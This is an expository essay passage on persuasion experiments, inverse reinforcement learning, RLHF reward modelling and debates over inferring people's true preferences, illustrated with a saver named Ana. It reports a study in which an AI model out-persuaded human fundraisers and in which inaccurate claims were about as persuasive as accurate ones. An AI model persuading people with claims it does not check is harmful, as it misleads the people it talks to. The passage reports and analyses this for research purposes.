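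There is more evidence about how people behave when they are told they are free to refuse than when they are told they "must" do something. In a French experiment by Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual (2000), someone asked strangers for bus fare. Only 10% gave any money, but 47.5% did when the request ended with a reminder that they were free to accept or refuse. Christopher Carpenter's (2013) meta-analysis of 42 studies found that this reminder generally makes people more likely to agree, but has less effect when they can decide later. The effect in the French experiment was larger than is typical.

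These results fit the idea that people value making their own decisions, so ordering them to do something makes it less attractive. But telling someone that she is free to refuse is also polite, and people may give more just because the request is polite. Stephen Rains's (2013) meta-analysis describes reactance as a mixture of anger and counterargument. If that is right, the word "must" can change both how people feel about an act and which reasons they think of. Finding out which matters more would take an experiment that measured people's feelings, their reasons and what they did.

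Asking for too much may have a similar effect. Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite experiments by Dale and Morgan in which recommending the highest possible contribution worked less well than recommending a moderate one and, if anything, lowered contributions. But the Berkeley students contributed more after messages recommending the maximum, so a large request doesn't always backfire. In Minnesota, people who had paid a federal tax penalty the year before reported about $6,300 less income than similar taxpayers after learning that the department would examine their returns. Coleman found this puzzling. It looks like defiance, but the subgroup was one of many and had only 311 taxpayers, including those who received no letter.

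The successful appeals rarely gave a direct order. The Berkeley messages set out a moral principle and described what a person who followed it would do. The Kyoto texts said "please". The Minnesota letter that seemed to work described how other people behave. So these experiments are better evidence about moral appeals in general than about the words "you should". To test those words, Ana's bank could send half of its customers "you should save this month" and the other half "you could save this month", and compare the two groups' balances.

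### Talking people into a donation

In a conversation, a persuader can answer questions and respond to doubts, which a message on a screen doesn't allow. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with an AI model and with professional fundraisers. The researchers recruited 2,888 people online, promised each a £1 bonus, and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Of the participants, 1,528 talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity in earlier campaigns. The other 341 had a conversation unrelated to politics or the donation. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about ten minutes.

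Compared with the unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, but most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts by those who gave. These are large effects for ten minutes of conversation, though the donors were giving away part of a small bonus they had just earned.

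The AI did more than urge people to donate. The researchers had instructed it to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so new beliefs are the obvious explanation for its effect, but the participants' own accounts don't single out this explanation. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including stirring emotions, making people anticipate regret and getting them to plan how they would give, where the difference was largest. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who felt convinced may simply have given high ratings on everything.

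Their experiments on political opinions provide better evidence that information matters. The AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, and it wrote 294 words per message to the debaters' 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, it made about a third as many checkable claims per conversation, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The donation experiment didn't test a restricted version like this, so we can't assume the amount of information also explains the donations. Earlier research on political action, such as signing petitions, found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act than at changing their minds.

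Even when information persuades people, it may not correct their mistakes. In the opinion experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. The rational listeners in Sobel and Crawford's model discount what they hear from a speaker with a stake in their decision, but these participants seem to have had little idea when to do so. An AI might persuade Ana to donate as effectively with a false reason as with a true one. To find out whether the conversations helped people act on their own values, researchers would need an AI that sometimes argued against donating and an independent measure of who had good reason to give.

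About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The effects on opinions had also faded. Among people they surveyed again five to ten months after a political conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the fundraising conversations had permanently changed how much people cared about the charity, or how much good they thought it did, we would expect them to have given more the second time as well. But some may have felt that they had already done their share, so a lasting change in their beliefs or values might not have shown up in what they gave.

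## Inferring a person's utility function from what they do

The researchers who measured tax payments and donations couldn't tell whether their messages had helped people act on their own values, because they had no separate measure of those values. One obvious way to get such a measure is to infer it from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a machine learns how to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

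*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for inferring a reward function from what someone does. An engineer who wants a machine to imitate a skilled driver can use any reward function that makes the machine drive well, even if it doesn't match what the driver wanted. Someone who wants to know what a person values needs the inferred function to be accurate. Most of the difficulties below concern only this second aim.

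### Working backwards from choices

Suppose an economist knows that all twelve months of last year were ordinary, and that Ana saved in nine of them and spent in three. To learn anything about her values from this record, the economist needs a rule that connects values to choices. According to Skalse and Abate, most methods assume that people always act optimally, follow the logit rule, or follow a close variant in which they maximise reward plus a bonus for random behaviour. If Ana always acted optimally and saving was always better, her three months of spending would be impossible. Under the logit rule, every possible record has some probability, so the economist can compare utility functions by how probable each makes Ana's record.

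Take two candidates, one on which saving is better by 1 and one on which spending is better by 1, and let β be 1. They give the record these probabilities, for any particular order of the months:

P(record | saving better) = 0.73⁹ × 0.27³

P(record | spending better) = 0.27⁹ × 0.73³

The first is e⁶, or about 403, times the second. An economist who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be almost certain that Ana values saving more. If the difference in utility can take any value, the best fit is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, which predicts her actual saving rate of 75%.

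When today's choice affects what happens later, the same rule applies to long-run value instead of immediate utility:

P(act a in situation s) ∝ e^(β·Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the reward from doing a in situation s, plus the reward the person can expect afterwards if she acts as well as possible from then on. An evening of study may be dull but still have a high Q because it leads to a better job.

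The inference is more likely to go wrong when people follow long plans. Suppose Ana studies every evening for a year to pass an exam, then puts her books away. Someone who thinks she enjoys studying will predict her evenings correctly until the exam is over. A method optimised only for predictive accuracy could easily produce that explanation, and a machine that used it to help her would buy her more textbooks, even though she only wanted to pass the exam.

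### Learning from comparisons

Companies that train chat assistants use the same formula. They show people two answers to a question and ask which is better. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard rule for the result:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·[r(A) − r(B)]))

where r(A) is the score that a reward model, usually a neural network, assigns to answer A. Developers adjust the reward model until it makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible. Then they train the assistant to give answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If 73% of people prefer A, its score should come out higher by 1 when β is 1, just as it did for Ana's saving. Developers normally use one β for every judgement, so a careful verdict counts exactly as much as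 a hasty guess.

These judgements, unlike Ana's bank statements, come from many people, who may want different things. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match each majority, the formula needs the preferred answer to score ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than the other. But the score differences between A and B, B and C, and C and A must add up to zero, so no reward function fits all three majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a reward model can fail in this way even if it captures every distinction between the answers. The best fit here scores all three answers equally, as if the raters had been guessing, although none of them made a mistake.

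### What unlimited data would leave open

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, asked how far this approach could go with unlimited data and computing power. He imagined having a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and a computer that could perform any calculation on it. The task is to find any reasonable account of what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and argued that nobody knows how to solve it.

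Predictive accuracy, the usual standard for a model, no longer helps, because the table already predicts everything Ana does. A machine that follows the table will do exactly what she would have done, including spending in March. To do better than Ana, the machine has to discard some of her behaviour as error, and the table doesn't show which entries are errors. The error model therefore determines everything the machine will do differently from her.

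Christiano accepted that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubted that such models would work for designing a city or running a company. He thought a full description of how people fall short of their goals would probably be no easier to write than a full description of how they behave.

In the earlier example, a person has ten seconds to name the prime factors of 82,717 for £100. If she fails and we apply the logit rule to the numbers she could have said, we will infer that she doesn't much want £100. We could avoid this by assuming that people choose well when a problem is easy and badly when it takes more calculation than they can manage. That assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the data. It also requires us to judge which problems are hard for her, and she might find this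 one easy but not want the money.

### One pattern of behaviour, many utility functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into theorems. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, and a planner p, which is the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. All her biases and slips belong to the planner. Her behaviour, or policy, π says what she does in every situation, so

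p(R) = π

Suppose an observer knows a person's behaviour π perfectly and wants to find their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This is because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. So without some assumption about the planner, the observer can't rule out any reward function from behaviour.

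Ana's saving rate of 0.73 in ordinary months fits all of these descriptions:

- β is 1, and saving is better by 1.
- β is 2, and saving is better by 0.5.
- β is −1, and spending is better by 1. A negative β means that she tends to choose the worse option.

If we reverse the utilities in emergencies, each description also gives the right rate of 0.27 for those months. Halving the difference and doubling β only changes the unit of utility, so it is harmless. Under the description with a negative β, however, her values are the opposite of the ones we started with. The economist's odds of 403 to 1 in favour of saving depended on setting β to 1. With β at −1, the same twelve months give odds of 403 to 1 in favour of spending.

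Further experiments can't show which description is right, because the ordinary one and the reversed one predict the same result for every experiment. Asking Ana won't show it either. A complete policy includes her answer to any question, so if she says that she values saving, we can choose a planner on which she also gets her values backwards when she talks about them.

The same problem affects the test for telling correction from pressure. The friend's remark looked like a correction because it seemed to raise Ana's β from 1 to 1.5. Under the reversed description, it moved her β from −1 to −1.5 and made her worse at getting what she wants.

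Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that a machine that knows nothing about the reward function has no safe policy. Whatever it does, under some reward function its loss compared with the best policy is at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, if the machine always saves for Ana in a given month, it does perfectly if saving is better and as badly as possible if spending is better. If it tosses a coin, it loses half of what is at stake on average in either case, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss.

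### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. It seems natural to do the same here and dismiss the idea of an Ana who systematically defeats her own purposes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument runs as follows:

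1. Anyone who has a planner and reward function that fit can recover the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Three absurd pairs require little more than the behaviour and a short instruction, so they are close to the simplest possible. In one, the person is fully rational and wants exactly what she does at every moment. In another, she values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless. In the last, she is perfectly anti-rational and hates everything she does.
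3. A sensible pair also has to specify her biases in detail, so it is probably more complex.
4. Reversing the signs in both halves of a sensible pair gives another pair that fits and is almost as simple, with the opposite reward function.

The pairs differ a great deal in what they imply about Ana's spending in March, and in what a machine should do for her:

| Description of Ana | Her spending in March | What a machine that served her would do |
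|---|---|---|
| Logit rule, β = 1, saving better in ordinary months | A mistake | Save in ordinary months and spend in emergencies |
| Fully rational | Exactly what she wanted | Copy whatever she does |
| Indifferent | Neither good nor bad for her | Anything at all |
| Anti-rational | The worst thing she could have done | Always do the opposite of what she does |
| Logit rule, β = −1, spending better in ordinary months | One of her few good choices | Spend in ordinary months and save in emergencies |

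Steps 1, 2 and 4 hold in any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list or negating a value. Step 3 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner has to include the size of this effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to include a verdict wherever people disagree about what is rational, as with the Allais lotteries. Those verdicts make the program longer because they aren't contained in the behaviour it has to explain.

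Other measures of simplicity don't seem to do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if the measure also counts how long the program takes to run. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but it could still allow a combination of them that treats Ana as fully rational in some situations and indifferent in others. It also wouldn't exclude the reversed pair, whose planner and reward function are about as complex as those of the original.

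*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post on the same theorem, explains why this is worse than the usual choice between theories. Suppose someone proposes that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but that hardly matters, because an engineer could use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine that acts on one may do something terrible according to the other. A reply to the post gives examples. We might think that someone who drinks coffee every morning does so out of weakness and would really rather not. We could equally think that someone who has never touched heroin really wants it, and is making a mistake by abstaining, because she would seek it out once she had tried it.

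Assuming that people are rational doesn't avoid such conclusions. In the comments on *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), Armstrong imagines someone being told at gunpoint to report being maximally happy. If we insist that people are always rational and truthful about their preferences, we have to conclude that this person loves being threatened in just this way.

### Adding assumptions about people

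Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but people evidently have some. They judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, even though the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines.

For Ana, we might assume that β is positive, which rules out the reversed description. We might also assume that the plans she makes a month ahead express her values better than what she does on the day, which would let us identify present bias. Neither assumption is outlandish, but the second could easily be false, because people's actions sometimes reflect their values better than their plans did.

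We could also look at how a person decides, as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house of kings and tens. She can lose only if her opponent, Bob, has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his manner that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could inspect her reasoning, we would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. This might be straightforward with a computer program, but with a brain we would need a further assumption about which activity is the estimate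 of winning.

In everyday life we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. This works very well in practice, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny it. They reply that we already rely on a great many assumptions about people when we interpret what we see.

One conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any human data. This objection has some force against the conjecture in step 3, which depends on what people are like, but it doesn't affect the theorems. The same reviewer noted that researchers already knew that simplicity doesn't guarantee the true reward function, and that existing methods still perform about as well as the people they learn from. That is enough for an engineer who wants to imitate a driver. Another reviewer thought the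 result about half the largest possible loss was hardly new, since Everitt and colleagues had proved almost the same thing. This reviewer also thought the draft didn't sufficiently justify its claim about the complexity of sensible pairs, but was persuaded by the reply to the reviews and called the result about simplicity the main contribution.

A researcher who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning gave a more practical defence in the comments on Armstrong's post. The researcher wrote that such methods are meant to learn short-term, practical preferences, not all of human value, and that people can then work out the harder questions with help from machines. Wei Dai answered that machines tend to help first with activities we understand mathematically, such as calculation and chess, and that moral philosophy would probably be among the last to benefit. The defence seems good enough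 for Ana's bank, which needs to know only whether she would like help with saving. It is less reassuring for a machine that acts for her in situations nobody considered when choosing the assumptions.

### How wrong the error model can be

In practice, the danger is an error model that is reasonable but slightly wrong (misspecification), since nobody seriously thinks that Ana's β is −1. Misspecification needn't produce any warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that fitting the wrong model of behaviour still gives a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own. For example, an economist who overlooks Ana's present bias would conclude that she wanted to spend.

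Skalse and Abate work out exactly which mistakes in an assumed error model are tolerable when data are unlimited. They use two standards for whether an inferred reward function is close enough to the true one. The looser standard requires the two functions to agree about which behaviour is best, and the stricter one requires them to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. An error model is robust to a mistake if fitting the model despite that mistake always gives a reward function that is close enough.

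Their central lemma turns this into a question about reward functions. Suppose we assume error model f, but people really follow g. We are safe if and only if g does to every reward function what f would do to an altered version of it, and the alteration always stays within the chosen standard. Skalse and Abate then prove that only three kinds of alteration, alone or combined, preserve the ranking of all behaviours:

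- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
- shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an act while keeping its average the same;
- adding γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any function of the situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. This works like a deposit that the person receives on entering a situation and pays back on leaving.

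Under the logit rule, multiplying the rewards is the only one of the three alterations that changes how someone behaves, and it has the same effect as changing β. So by the stricter standard, the rule tolerates a wrong value of β, provided it is positive, but no other mistake. By the looser standard, it tolerates any pattern of errors in which every act has some chance of being chosen and the best act is always the most likely. An economist who applies the logit rule to someone who actually trembles will therefore identify that person's best acts correctly, but the inferred sizes of the differences will mean little.

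The difference between the two standards can matter. Suppose Ana takes more care in emergencies, so that β is 1 in ordinary months and 2 in emergencies, while the better option is always better by 1. An economist who assumes that β is always 1 will infer a difference of 1 in ordinary months and 2 in emergencies. The economist will still correctly conclude that she should save in ordinary months and spend in emergencies. But suppose her bank can only set up one standing order, which applies every month, and 60% of months are ordinary. Always saving is better than always spending by an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 a month. With the inferred utilities, this difference becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so a bank that relies on them will choose the wrong order.

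Present bias fails even the looser standard, because the act Ana chooses most often in ordinary months is the worse one.

### Small mistakes and large ones

These results show which mistakes are tolerable, but they don't take the size of a mistake into account. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small mistake about behaviour leads to only a small mistake about values. They measure the mistake about behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the assumed and actual probabilities of each act agree and grows as they differ more.

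They first show that when acts vary continuously, like the amount someone saves, we can get a person's values badly wrong even if our model of their behaviour is almost right. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred values is more than half of the largest possible.

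A nearly accurate model of a person can still mislead us about what they want if it misses a quirk in the exact behaviour we observe. Suppose we see Ana save 90% of a bonus and conclude that she loves saving. Our model of her might be right about almost everything, except that if she hated saving, she would be a billion times as likely as we think to save an amount extremely close to 90%. If that range is narrow enough, the quirk barely affects her overall behaviour. But given that she did save 90%, it makes it far more probable that she hates saving. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, since someone has to design the quirk to match the data.

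Their second answer assumes that the logarithm of each act's probability is a strongly concave function of the unknown values, meaning that its graph curves downwards at no less than some fixed rate c. Roughly, this excludes people who choose chocolate over vanilla but switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more attractive. Then

average squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × average divergence in behaviour

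So a better model of behaviour gives a tighter limit on the error in values. If Ana's β is really 1.1 and we assume 1, the divergence in an ordinary month is only about 0.001, and we infer that saving is better by 1.1 instead of 1. But because the limit applies to the squared error, we have to reduce the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these limits can be very loose. Suppose there are two possible acts, rewards are no greater than 1, and we assume that someone discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step when she really uses 0.9. Their formula then gives an upper limit of 360. For comparison, the divergence between Ana with present bias and Ana without it is about 0.17.

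The simulations are more encouraging than these worst cases. In one set, an agent on a grid could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and the researchers tried to infer the goal's value. Some agents were short-sighted, and others were overconfident about controlling their movements. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

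They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumes near-perfect play will therefore be wrong about where they were trying to land. The researchers inferred the pad's location more accurately as they moved the assumed model step by step towards the players' actual behaviour.

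In these experiments, the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of the pad, and nobody doubted that the players wanted to land on it. Hong and colleagues also assume throughout that, under the true error model, the true values fit the data better than any others. Because of these restrictions, their results can be compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's. If we already know roughly how someone errs, small mistakes about her errors usually do little harm, but we can't get that rough knowledge from her behaviour alone. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

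### People who are still learning

Ana may also get better at choosing while the economist watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before finding out that she likes thrillers. A service that assumed her early choices showed what she likes would misjudge her tastes.

They first assume only that her average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is the best one, but can't find out how much she values the other options. For example, someone who saves every month from the start may care only about saving, or may like saving and spending equally and never have had a reason to switch. No method can tell which is true from her behaviour, because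 she makes the best choice every month in both cases.

More is possible if she follows the logit rule throughout, using estimates of her utilities that improve with experience. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and works backwards:

u(save) − u(spend) = (1/β) × ln(share of months saved / share of months spent)

For Ana, ln(0.73/0.27)/1 comes to about 1, as it should. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero if her own estimates improve fast enough and she keeps choosing every option now and then. The method requires knowing β. They also concede that even their logit learner is too idealised, because she must eventually know her utilities perfectly.

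So someone who errs in a known way reveals more about her values than someone who never errs. Hong and colleagues mention that Lawrence Chan and colleagues similarly found that an observer who knows a person's type of irrationality can learn more from her than from a perfect expert. The economist can tell from Ana's occasional spending that saving matters to her only moderately. If her friend talked her out of every mistake, she would be better off, but the economist could no longer tell whether saving was better by 1 or by 100.

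### Trusting some judgements more than others

Horter and colleagues try to improve RLHF by giving each human judgement its own β. Before training the reward model, they ask another language model how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. If that probability is D, they set

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half, and k sets how sharply it drops. Judgements that look sound get a β near 1, and those that look biased get a β near 0 and so have little influence.

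They tested this on questions designed to mislead. In the best known, people read about Linda, a bright former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues didn't collect new human judgements. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained language models on the results, and counted how often the models then gave the correct answer. On the larger of two sets of questions, with 2,900 in the test, the results were:

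| Training of the language model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None on these judgements | 42.4% |
| Standard, with β = 1 for every judgement | 1.8% |
| A separate β for each judgement | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1. Under the logit rule, when three in four raters prefer the biased answer, it scores higher by ln(3)/β, so changing β changes the size of the gap but never which answer is ahead. If β can vary between judgements, one sound judgement at β = 0.9 can outweigh three biased ones at β = 0.1, putting the sound answer ahead by about 1.7.

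The standard method also did much worse than its raters, who preferred the correct answer a quarter of the time. The language model learned to give whatever scored highest, so the raters' three-to-one preference for the biased answer became near unanimity. Commenters on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* disagree about how general this problem is. One treats a reward model's score as true utility plus error and cites a proof that choosing the highest score still leads to very high utility if the two are independent and extreme errors are rare enough compared with extreme utilities. Another objects that the error is by definition the gap between the score and the utility, so there is no reason to expect it to be independent of either. The first commenter agrees that independence is the weakest part of the argument. In the simulated judgements, the errors always favoured the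 biased answer, and maximising the score made the errors worse.

Horter and colleagues' method needs information about which judgements are biased. Part of it comes from the language model that acts as judge. Compared with standard training, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where it did little better than guess. The rest comes from the researchers, who used about twenty labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong and reversed its verdicts there. They also chose the values of k and t that best separated correct answers from biased ones.

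These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and for Linda they are easy to defend, because probability theory determines which answer is right. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it is paternalistic to use a language model to overrule what people say they prefer, and defend it only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. A judge might attribute Ana's spending in March to present bias and give it a β near 0, but that is harder to defend, because no theorem shows that she should have saved.

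## Judging whether the inferred utility function describes what the person values

Suppose an economist overcomes these difficulties and finds a model that predicts everything Ana does, including the choices that look like present bias. The economist treats Ana's utilities for saving and spending as her values, and the 0.4 by which she multiplies later benefits as a bias. The model would make the same predictions if the economist instead said that Ana cares more about today than about next year, and that she got what she wanted in March. So we can't tell from a good fit which part of the formula describes what Ana values and which part describes her errors.

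### A rational agent in a faulty shell

Some economists already advise governments and firms as if they could tell whether an inferred utility function describes what a person values. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend presenting options in ways that steer people towards what is best for them, without forbidding anything. They count a decision as bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach preference purification. The economist removes the errors from a person's choices and uses the preferences that remain to measure that person's welfare.

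Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this models a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has complete and consistent preferences. The shell loses information on its way to the agent and makes mistakes in carrying out the agent's decisions. Psychologists have studied the shell closely, but nobody has explained how the agent would arrive at its preferences.

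Their main example adapts one from *Nudge*. Joe eats in a cafeteria, where he takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. The director wants to arrange the counter to suit what Joe really prefers. By Thaler and Sunstein's test, she needs to know what he would choose without his limitations. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. They argue that he might choose just as Joe does:

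1. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.
2. Those facts settle the matter only if there is a correct way for him to weigh health against enjoyment. Nothing in decision theory or behavioural economics shows that there is.
3. If there isn't, his reasoning leaves the choice open. He still feels what Joe feels, so he is drawn to whatever is at the front.
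4. He breaks no rule of reasoning by following that inclination.

So Joe didn't necessarily make a mistake just because his choice depends on the display. If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to settle on a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily. But the director couldn't find out which one, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

A small calculation shows why the psychology doesn't need an inner agent. Say that cake scores 3 for enjoyment and 0 for health, while fruit scores 1 and 2, and that Joe gives health a weight w and enjoyment the rest:

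value = w × health + (1 − w) × enjoyment

If the cake is at the front, Joe thinks more about enjoyment and w is 0.4, so cake is worth 1.8 to him and fruit 1.4. If the fruit is at the front, w rises to 0.6, so cake is worth 1.2 and fruit 1.6. These two weights explain everything he does, so calling 0.6 the correct weight explains nothing more about him.

Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent can be found in psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking. They argue that reflective thinking evolved later and mostly helps when automatic thinking has difficulty, and that it may not be able to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

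Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Households often choose an energy supplier that charges them more than a rival would for exactly the same gas or electricity. We can rank these offers objectively, by price, and so know which one the customer would want. We have no such ranking for the coffee mugs in an experiment that Infante and colleagues cite. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned one wanted $7.12 to give it up. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but we can't tell from that which is wrong.

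### Hausman's reply

Hausman agreed that people contain no such agent, but denied that preference purification needs one. He described someone who generally cares about her health and appearance, occasionally binges on sugar, and deeply regrets it afterwards. Her concerns and regrets let us conclude that she would rather have fruit than cake, and she can confirm or dispute this herself.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, answer that regret depends on the situation too. When Joe notices his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. He thinks that health matters, that small pleasures matter, and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. We could ask him which situation brings out his true self, but his answer may also depend on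 where he is when we ask.

Hausman seems right that we can call a choice mistaken without believing in a hidden reasoner. One way is to look for the consistent preferences closest to a person's actual ones, as Buchak suggests. This compares her attitudes with each other and makes no claim about how her mind produced them. In Hausman's example, nearly everything about the person favours fruit, so the closest consistent version of her eats fruit. But if Joe takes cake on half his visits and fruit on the other half, making him a consistent cake eater means changing as many choices as making him a consistent fruit eater.

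The disagreement is therefore partly about how many people are like Joe. We could find out by asking people in both situations. Hausman's description fits someone who still says, when she is hungry and standing in front of the cake, that she would rather be the sort of person who takes the fruit, but not someone whose opinion depends on which food is in front of her.

### Judging welfare from choices alone

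Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences altogether. They distinguish the options from circumstances that shouldn't matter to someone judging the person's welfare, such as the order of the dishes or an irrelevant number that she has just heard. They then use a strict definition of "better":

x is better for her than y if she never chooses y, in any circumstances, when x is available

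Joe sometimes takes cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so neither is better for him. If he never takes a stale sandwich when cake is available, then cake is better for him than the sandwich.

This relation never forms a cycle, however erratic the person is. Suppose that a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. If we offered her all three, she would have to choose one, but each option would have a better one available, so she could choose none. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice.

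If we never overrule a choice, we can't say what people value in many of the cases we care about. For example, Ana chooses a month ahead to save, but on the day she chooses to spend. We could trust the earlier choice because temptation was far away, or the later one because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is near. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices can't settle which one to trust. We could ask Ana to choose between the two, but she would have to do so in advance, when she is as far from the temptation as she was when she chose to save. To give that choice priority, we would need another choice between choices, and so on without end.

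Random error makes the problem worse, because the logit rule gives every option some chance of being chosen. If Ana spends in even one ordinary month out of a hundred, we can no longer say that saving is better for her in ordinary months, unless we have a reason to ignore that month.

Bernheim and Rangel do allow us to ignore some choices. Americans in Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know that traffic comes from the right. They have misperceived their options, and what they do when paying attention is a better guide to what they want. Evidence other than the choices themselves, such as a test of what someone knew or a scan showing damage to her vision, can help identify such cases. On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options when she made it and it conflicts with choices she made when she understood them.

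That covers Ana if she misread a letter from the bank. It doesn't cover her if she knew the month was ordinary and spent anyway, which is when a friend is most likely to tell her she should have saved. Bernheim and Rangel mention in a note that impairments that stop people from doing what they desire could also count. But we would have to know which act Ana desired before we could diagnose one in her.

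### Prices that people make up as they go

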